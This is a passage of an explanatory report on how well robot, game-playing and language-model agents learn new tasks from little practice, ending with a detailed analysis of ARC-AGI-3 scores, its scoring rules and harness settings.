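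Success rates vary much more than the demonstrations suggest. In *Gemini Robotics 2*, the software company eesel AI reads DeepMind's own chart as showing that the model succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions with a simple two-fingered gripper. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded 40% of the time at sealing a ziplock bag and 36% of the time at a screwing task. Unscrewing was easier, probably because the robot does not have to keep two parts aligned while turning one. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also concluded that dexterity still lagged.

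These figures may already be out of date. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor, which it described as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity and reliability.

### What GEN-1's 99% means

In April 2026 the company Generalist announced GEN-1, which it said raised average success rates to 99% on tasks where earlier models achieved 64%. Those averages match the three tasks for which it published comparisons:

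| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist calls these tasks simple and says that not every task it tried reached such rates. The 99% is therefore an average over some of its successes, not an estimate of how GEN-1 would do on a task a customer picked at random.

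The figure is quite credible for the tasks themselves. Generalist shows GEN-1 folding more than 200 boxes in a row. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fold 200 in a row about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 98% would do so less than 2% of the time. A company can choose which run to publish, but a model that failed often would almost never produce a run this long.

Generalist first trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices as they worked. It then trained the model on about an hour of robot data for each result, so the tests were not zero-shot. The earlier data contained no robots, so the model had to learn both the task and the robot's body from that hour. This is impressive sample efficiency, and the first column of the table suggests that the earlier training makes it possible. However, it is unclear whether the hour includes the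 robot's practice during RL, which Generalist also used. Any comparison with a person also has to count the earlier training, which amounts to about 57 years of continuous activity.

Most robot models may first become useful when developers fine-tune them for particular robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers a service that lets developers upload their own data and fine-tune the company's latest models for their robots.

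### What RL adds after imitation

A robot trained only by imitation tends to copy its demonstrators' pace and hesitations. Remote control makes this worse, since operators cannot feel what the robot touches and usually work slowly. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, which uses RL on the robot's own experience to improve its success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The company says the model can double throughput (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025). Generalist also credits learning from experience for part of the speed of its GEN-1 model, which folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than its demonstrations.

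The RL versions of π\*0.6 were specialists, each tuned for one task. Ai and colleagues used recordings of these specialists practising to train π0.7. The recordings varied in quality, so the researchers labelled each one with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When running the robot, they prompt the model for high speed, a quality score of 5 and no mistakes, much as the Multi-Game Decision Transformer was steered toward a high return.

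The single π0.7 network matched the RL specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and had higher throughput in box building and the harder laundry test. It did better against its specialists than Newt did against its own. But the π0.7 comparison used specialists built on an older model, so it does not show that a generalist would beat specialists built on π0.7. Removing all recordings of robots acting on their own from its training data made π0.7 worse on all of these tasks. Those recordings also included ordinary test runs, so RL accounts for only part of the benefit.

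RL has therefore narrowed the gap between generalists and specialists on familiar tasks, but it has helped less with unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues list having the robot practise a new task with RL as future work.

### Why robots lag behind game-playing agents

The main difficulty is getting enough practice. An Atari emulator can run many copies of a game faster than real time and restart each one instantly. A robot that takes five minutes to load a dishwasher, then waits a minute while someone unloads it, gets ten attempts an hour, which makes practice on the scale of Agent57's infeasible. Failed attempts can also break a plate or the robot, and as grippers and motors wear, the same command gradually stops producing the same movement.

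Robots also lack information that people rely on. π0.5 and π0.7 receive camera images and joint positions but no touch data. A person screwing in a bulb can feel the thread catch, while these models have to infer contact from the images and the movement of the joints.

Slow trials also make measurement unreliable. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will succeed seven times or fewer in about a third of ten-trial tests. Developers also choose different measures. In the T-shirt test, the operators completed 90.9% of the steps and π0.7 85.6%, although their success rates were almost equal. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot running π0.6 at a commercial cleaner's worked autonomously 92% of the time. That figure measures how often people had to help, but not how well the robot folded.

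Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Generalist produced the main results above by testing their own models on robots and objects they chose, so the percentages cannot show which model is best. To rank the models fairly, outside evaluators would need to run them on the same robots and tasks, without knowing which model was in control, and repeat each task far more than ten times.

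## Can an agent learn a new task from a few attempts?

Some agents can learn a new task from a few attempts if it resembles the tasks they trained on. In 2023 a DeepMind agent worked out the hidden rules of unfamiliar puzzles within a few minutes, improving about as fast as people did. Newt and most robot models need fine-tuning to master a new task, but the DeepMind agent improved through in-context learning, by remembering its earlier attempts. Developers can train agents specifically to learn this way.

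### Training an agent to explore

Ordinary RL rewards each attempt separately, so an agent gains nothing by spending one attempt on finding out what would help in the next. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) gives the agent several attempts at the same task, preserves its memory between them and rewards the total:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{attempt}}^{\,n}\; R^{(n)}\right]$$

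Here $R^{(n)}$ is the return from attempt $n$, counting from zero, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma_{\text{attempt}}$ makes later attempts count for less. The average is over many tasks. This version comes from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which sets $\gamma_{\text{attempt}}$ to 0.6 by default.

Suppose a safe route is worth 0.5, and an unexplored route has a 40% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. With one attempt, the agent should take the safe route, because the unexplored one is worth only 0.4 on average. Now suppose the agent has two attempts, and the second counts 0.6 times as much as the first. Taking the safe route twice is worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80. Exploring first is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.82, because the agent can take the better route on its second attempt. Training across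 many tasks slowly adjusts the network's weights until it explores and uses its memory of the result to choose the next route. Testers then freeze the weights, so any further improvement has to come from memory.

### XLand's generated games

An agent that trains on only a few tasks can memorise their solutions, so meta-RL needs an enormous supply of tasks. DeepMind's XLand can provide one. Each task consists of a landscape, a set of other players and a goal for every player. A program generates the goals by combining simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing the opponent.

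Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested each task in ten sample games. They kept a task only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent usually beat a player that moved at random, and the random player did badly. In one experiment, removing this selection cut the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%.

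The researchers trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes over 200 billion steps. That much play would take more than 800 years at XLand's normal speed.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of held-out test tasks, and the researchers judged the rest impossible for people too. This standard is easy to meet, since the agent could earn some reward by meeting its goal for just one of the 900 steps in a two-minute game. Its median score of 112% is relative to other trained agents, not people. On a separate set of hand-written games, it met its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps, which is stronger evidence of skill.

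These agents had only one attempt at each test game and could not see their reward, but they sometimes experimented during the attempt. In one game, the purple cube had to be near both a yellow and a black cube, which had to stay apart from each other. The agent moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds before it happened to put the purple one between the other two. For harder games, the researchers fine-tuned the agent for 100 million steps, which often helped a great deal. DeepMind describes this as 30 minutes of training, measured in computing time, which is equivalent to about five months of play at normal speed.

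### The Adaptive Agent

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added repeated attempts and hidden rules to XLand. Their Adaptive Agent, AdA, had one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each at every training task. The landscape and objects reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory until the last attempt ended.

Suppose AdA has to stand near a purple cube, but there is none in sight. Two hidden rules apply: putting a yellow sphere next to a black cube replaces both with a purple cube, and putting the sphere next to a black pyramid makes both disappear. On its first attempt, AdA tries the sphere with the pyramid, loses both and earns no reward. On the second, it remembers that this failed, tries the black cube instead and gets the purple one. On the third, it goes straight to the right pair and spends more of the attempt collecting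 reward.

AdA behaved much like this in a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears. With one or two attempts, it tried different combinations and found either the solution or a dead end. By the eighth attempt, it scored nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, each combining one of 50,000 landscapes with one of 500,000 games. A selection program favoured tasks where AdA seemed to fall well short of the best possible score on its last attempt, which worked much better than choosing tasks at random. A smaller pool of 200 million tasks gave worse results, especially on the tasks AdA found hardest. The network also needed a memory that gave it access to specific earlier moments, and it failed to adapt when its memory kept only a running summary.

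AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks generated in the same way as its training tasks, with a particularly large gain on the second attempt. Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. On most of them, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few attempts. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each improved than of who played better. AdA had never seen these tasks, but it had at least a century of practice in XLand.

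AdA's failures suggest how far its training carried over to new tasks. People could solve Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA could not; such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, Bauer and colleagues also found that human demonstrations could not make up for what the training tasks lacked. AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts, about twice as many as it ever had in training. A version trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour.

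### Copying the process of learning

Meta-RL on this scale needs a simulator that can run billions of steps. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to teach in-context learning from recordings. Gato could not improve by trial and error, and they suspected this was because its recordings showed experts that had already finished learning. They instead recorded the whole training of many RL agents, each on its own task, and trained a transformer to predict every action:

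$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\bigl(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\, o^{(n)}_t\bigr)$$

Here $n$ indexes the recorded agent, $o_t$ is what it observes at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is its history of observations, actions and rewards over several episodes. The recorded agents improve over their histories, so the transformer has to learn how experience leads to improvement to predict their actions well. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer also trained on recordings of agents learning, but its memory was too short to capture their improvement.

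In one test, Dark Room, an agent that knows its own position has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Algorithm Distillation learned new tasks like this one without any change to its weights, and needed less experience than the RL algorithms it had copied. It also coped with a small change in the kind of task. After training on problems with ten options where the odd-numbered ones usually gave rewards, it could still learn when the even-numbered ones did.

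*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network trained to predict the best action directly from the current situation and a collection of past interactions with the same task. Training requires tasks for which good actions are already known. The trained network behaves roughly as if it picks one guess about the task that fits the evidence and acts on it. In Dark Room, where the goal could be in any of 81 squares, an agent that had visited 20 without reward would head for one of the other 61. It therefore explores without a separate reward for novelty.

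### What Vintix II learned across ten domains

These early tests used small, simple worlds. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) applied the second method to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. The network has 928 million weights and learned from about 710 million recorded steps. The researchers kept another 46 tasks, from all ten domains, out of training. On their scale, random play scores 0% and the agent that supplied the demonstrations scores 100%.

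With up to 2,500 steps of expert play in its memory, Vintix II scored 102% on held-out driving tasks, 100% in ControlGym, which covers the control of physical systems, 92% in building climate control, and 78% in managing energy use across groups of buildings. When it started with an empty memory, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but noticeably worse in Meta-World and a set of tasks for two robot hands.

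An agent that starts with an empty memory can score well on a held-out task without learning quickly. If the task differs only slightly from the training tasks, the agent may already have a policy that works. In seven domains, increasing the demonstrations from 500 steps to 4,000 made little difference, which fits this explanation, though 500 steps may also have been enough to learn the task. Demonstrations mattered more in Meta-World, where the held-out tasks were different jobs for the robot arm. Polubarov and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, conclude that agents of this kind are good at using what they know but still limited at exploring.

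Vintix II also cannot attempt a task in a new domain. It has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions, so a robot with different joints would need new networks.

### Language models that revise their own instructions

Language models largely avoid this restriction, because text and pictures can describe almost any task. The models can also write down what went wrong and read it before trying again. Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to do this with meta-RL and compared it with the same model trained by ordinary RL. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

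| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | Meta-RL, first attempt | Meta-RL, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Simulated online shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and shopping, the meta-RL agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of an agent that had learned to explore. But each new attempt started from the same position, so in Minesweeper the agent could remember where a mine had been. It did learn from experience, but some of what it learned applied only to that board. A test with text-based household chores gives better evidence of transfer. After training on four types of chore, the meta-RL agent succeeded 81% of the time at a fifth type, compared with 58% for ordinary RL, and 50% of the time at a sixth, compared with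 36%. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games against other agents and rewards only the final episode.

An agent may not need this special training. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 new games so that models could not have read about them, and tested whether four vision-language models improved by revising their own instructions, with their weights fixed. After every five episodes, the model reviewed recordings of its play, listed its mistakes and rewrote a short guide for the next round. The test ran for ten rounds in each of two games.

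In LastStand, the player has to survive on a floor whose tiles fall away one at a time. The researchers took the guide from each model's best round and tested it in three changed versions of the game. The first two columns of scores show the fraction of the maximum time that the model survived. The other columns show the change in that fraction when the model used its guide.

| Model | No guide | Best round | Different random layout | Tiles fall in clusters | Falling tiles follow the player |
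|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.79 | +0.28 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.31 | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.42 | 0.96 | +0.29 | +0.42 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.23 | 0.93 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

All four models improved greatly at the game they practised. Choosing the best of ten rounds exaggerates the gains somewhat, but the gains are far too large to be due to luck. The Claude and Gemini guides mostly advised finding a safe tile and standing still, which works badly when whole clusters of tiles fall. GPT-5.5's guide advised moving briefly and then looking again, which worked in both versions. No guide helped much when the falling tiles followed the player.

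Further practice could also make a guide worse. The two Claude models' scores fell by between 0.40 and 0.52 from their best round to their last, so an agent that always used its latest revision would have lost most of what it had gained.

In the other game, SharedFloor, two copies of a model must fill orders together. The gains were much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5's gain of 0.02 could be due to chance. But the guides helped in all 12 tests with rearranged workbenches and items. They contained advice such as checking what the teammate is holding, which applies wherever the workbenches stand. Lin and colleagues tested only two games, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the results are better evidence of how such learning can fail than of how well the best current models learn.

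### Does fast learning carry over to a different kind of task?

Researchers often call a test "out of distribution" when the tasks are only modestly new. In one such test in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), a simulated cheetah has to run at higher speeds than in training. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further. It trains an agent on six types of task in a simple grid world and tests it on four others. The agent still did well, but the new tasks took place in the same grid world.

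More varied training might eventually produce a general ability to learn. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tests this idea with transformers that learn simple linear functions from examples. Each function corresponds to a direction, and the researchers varied the range of training directions from a narrow cone to all directions (180 degrees). When the range was below about 120 degrees, the transformers learned functions inside it but failed outside it. Above that threshold, they succeeded in all directions. This is encouraging because the training did not have to cover every possible task. But games and robot tasks have no such simple measure of variety, so nobody can say how close XLand's 25 billion tasks come to a similar threshold.

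For agents trained by RL, the evidence therefore supports fast learning within a family of tasks but provides little information about learning outside it. None of these experiments tested that directly by putting an agent like AdA in a different kind of world, such as Atari, and measuring whether it learned faster there than a new agent. Language models can at least attempt a much wider range of tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 tests them on games whose rules they have to discover.

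### Keeping what was learned

Fast learning is much less useful if the agent soon forgets what it learned. AdA lost its memory after every series of attempts, and Lumine 2 can remember only a few minutes of play. A language model can save notes that last as long as its developers store them, but the notes help only if the model records the right information and finds it when needed.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this with 120 professional tasks, each a sequence of five related assignments. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's computer chip, then needs that list for later work on testing and security. The models' weights stay fixed, but their notes and saved procedures carry over between assignments and between tasks. When agents received feedback after a failure and could submit once more, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of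 the assignments and completed all five in only 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, the feedback and second submission raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though some of the gain may have come from the second chance alone.

The completion rates could be low even if the agents remembered what they had learned. Assignments have about 27 requirements on average, and the agent has to meet them all. An agent that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of assignments. A failure also ends the task, so the assignments after it count as failed too.

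Measuring an agent's memory properly requires retesting it on earlier tasks. If it scores 80% on a task, learns several others and then scores 60% on the first, forgetting has lowered its score by 20 percentage points. *PATH-Bench* (2026) measures such losses in language-model agents, along with how much learning one task helps with earlier and later ones. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an average score taken at the end can hide a skill that the agent lost and later relearned.

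We lack good evidence about learning over weeks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds that most tests of language-model agents are short and self-contained, and that agents that score high on them often fail to adapt over longer periods or reuse their skills. Most robot tests last only seconds or minutes, according to *Physical AI*. In one of the longest runs it describes, a robot controlled by π\*0.6 made espresso for 13 hours, but that run tested whether the robot could keep doing a job it already knew.

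## What did ARC-AGI-3 show about games with unknown rules?

In March 2026, the best language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9%, and on nearly every level it needed fewer moves than the typical person who completed that level. This is better evidence of fast learning than any result from XLand or Atari, because each game has its own rules and goal. But Astra's score depended heavily on what the test software let it remember, and the games are all small puzzles that behave in a perfectly regular way.

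### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to make the 135 games by hand (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

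In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects and work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. The first level of a game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They assumed only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals. They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and the others in the set. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

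Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different rules, so developers can't easily train for them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of these, called "semi-private", through the companies' own servers, which carries a small risk of leaking the games. It keeps the remaining 55 for a contest in which programs run offline. High scores on the public games mean little by themselves. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that replays human moves and gets 100% on all of them.

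### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores an agent by how many actions it needs on its first encounter with a game. For each completed level:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the human baseline. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 1% on that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning, writing notes and running code are not counted.

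Official tests end an agent's run once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, which saves money. The agent in the example would therefore have been stopped after 50 moves and scored zero. As a result, the test can't distinguish an agent that learns slowly from one that never learns.

Later levels count for more, with each level's weight equal to its number. Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

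$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + (4 \times 0.25) + 0}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

The final score is the average over all games. A single level can score up to 115%, so quick play on one level can make up for slow play on another, but no game can score above 100%.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the median player's count would replace it, mainly because a lucky early choice could make the second-best result nearly impossible to match. It also raised the maximum score on each level from 100% to 115%. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 10, an agent that took 20 would have scored 16% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

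ARC Prize puts the overall effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. That is far too small to explain a rise from under 1% to over 60%, so the broad comparison between March and September is sound. But the effect could be larger for an agent in the middle of the scale, and small differences between scores from before and after the changes mean little. The April 2026 paper already uses the new rule, so the summer and autumn scores are on the same scale.

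### What the human baseline represents

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and had about ten of them try each candidate game once. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that at least two people beat each game, which is a much weaker claim than saying most people can beat most games.

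In the published results for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The private games are harder than the public ones. Some people may have given up, since the typical failed attempt lasted about six of the 20 minutes allowed.

The baseline for each level is the median among testers who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would score, mainly because it requires completing every game.

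The baseline is less demanding as a measure of efficiency. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to think long before pressing a key.

### Why the early models failed

At the March 2026 launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored lowest, at 0.10%. The next versions did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize's staff used AI coding tools to help review 160 recordings of these two models on the public games, then checked the findings by hand. They describe the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

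The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. By its fourth move in the painting game, Opus 4.7 had worked out that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen the other key apply paint. But it never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for ones described in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

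Completing a level could leave a model with a false idea of the rules. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough for the mistake not to matter, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 built on its earlier mistake and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

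### The dispute over the harness

Some of this confusion came from the harness, the software between the model and the game, which ARC Prize had deliberately kept minimal. ARC Prize gave the model no tools and used a short prompt to explain that it was playing a game and should try to win. The harness carried the model's visible reply over to the next turn.

ARC Prize had a good reason for this. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with a specially built harness mostly measure its designers' ingenuity, and that a truly general system shouldn't need one.

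OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) raised the more basic objection that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations, which it calls compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning.

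When OpenAI turned on both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. This makes the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5 less certain, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move would keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing. But lost reasoning can't explain every failure, since Opus 4.7's error in ka59 carried over from one level to the next.

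Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

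### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
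| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Extra reasoning made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra did far better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Remembering what had happened in the game apparently helped more than thinking longer about each move.

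In the Standard results, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, which fits this explanation. A model with private reasoning turned off may work out more of its answer in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. With low effort, some of that work moves into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the article's title goes too far, because Astra's result needed a better model as well as a better memory. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, it still reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games.

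The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so its scores help in comparing models. The Provider Adapter is a fairer test of whether an AI agent can learn a new game, because people also remember what they were thinking one move ago. But ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same gap for newer models in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter, but scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

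### What a game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize says a human attempt costs roughly $13, plus a $5 bonus for success. If people completed 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each completed game would cost about $35. The cost is probably higher for the private games, because fewer people finish them, but in September a person was still much cheaper than Astra.

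With the Provider Adapter, Astra cost less to run when it reasoned more, probably because it made better decisions and needed fewer turns. Much cheaper systems also do fairly well. ARC Prize's contest limits entrants to modest hardware without internet access, and Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard by running an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. The entry was built for the benchmark, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a commercial model's, but it does show that learning such games does not require enormous computing power.

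### Rules, states and plans in writing

Astra's notes help explain why it needed so few moves. With the Standard harness, it wrote down the objects, their positions, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Astra also listed which cell to click for each operation, so it didn't have to find the controls again.

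These notes are a kind of world model. DreamerV3 builds its world model by adjusting millions of weights until its predictions match a long record of play, whereas Astra can write a rule after seeing a few moves and apply it to new positions. Astra can then work through many possible plans without making a move, and only the moves it makes count against its score.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a separate harness, PRO-LONG, that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. Another of its programs compared predictions with what happened. Human players had no such tools, or even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

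In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made this method explicit with Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan. Using two Claude models, Schema scored about 99% on the public games in July, when the best verified GPT score on them was 13.3%. The comparison favors Schema, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80% with a stronger model and kept the better result. But a second run alone could hardly produce such a large gain, so the written rules probably account for much of it.

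ARC Prize did not measure how much Astra's shorthand contributed. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. Good notes may therefore partly result from understanding the game, as well as contribute to it.

### The part played by RL

Astra's weights stayed fixed during the games, so it learned the rules in context, and RL could only have helped before the games began. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pre-training, RL and alignment, without describing the tasks used or what each part contributed. RL may have taught Astra to test ideas and keep track of long tasks, but OpenAI has published no experiment that separates this from the effect of pre-training on a huge amount of text.

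It is also unclear how much practice Astra had on similar games. A model with a lot of such practice would have needed less skill at learning from scratch. A company could generate thousands of games in the style of the 25 public ones and train a model on them with RL. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated its numbers into colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. There is no comparable evidence about Astra, and the private games were designed to make such training less useful.

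Agents that relied more directly on RL have done much worse. A preview contest in 2025 used three hidden games, and the winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned by RL which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, more than any language model at the launch in March, although the games were different. ARC Prize describes StochasticGoose's method as an informed search that tries as many actions as possible so that it might win by chance.

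Frieder's 2026 system had no learned exploration policy and did not train any weights on the test games. Its agents tried short sequences of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs to files. One version switched to weights trained with RL six hours into its nine-hour run. Frieder credits the system's performance to many design and training choices.

### A forecast overturned

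Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI in the number of actions they used. It thought that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%. ARC Prize now thinks the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

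This matters because low sample efficiency has been one of the most consistent weaknesses of RL agents, and even AdA learned quickly only in worlds like those it had trained in. Astra learned games with separately invented rules and goals from about as little play as people needed. Under Chollet's 2019 standard, Astra's enormous earlier training also counts, but the number of actions doesn't include it.

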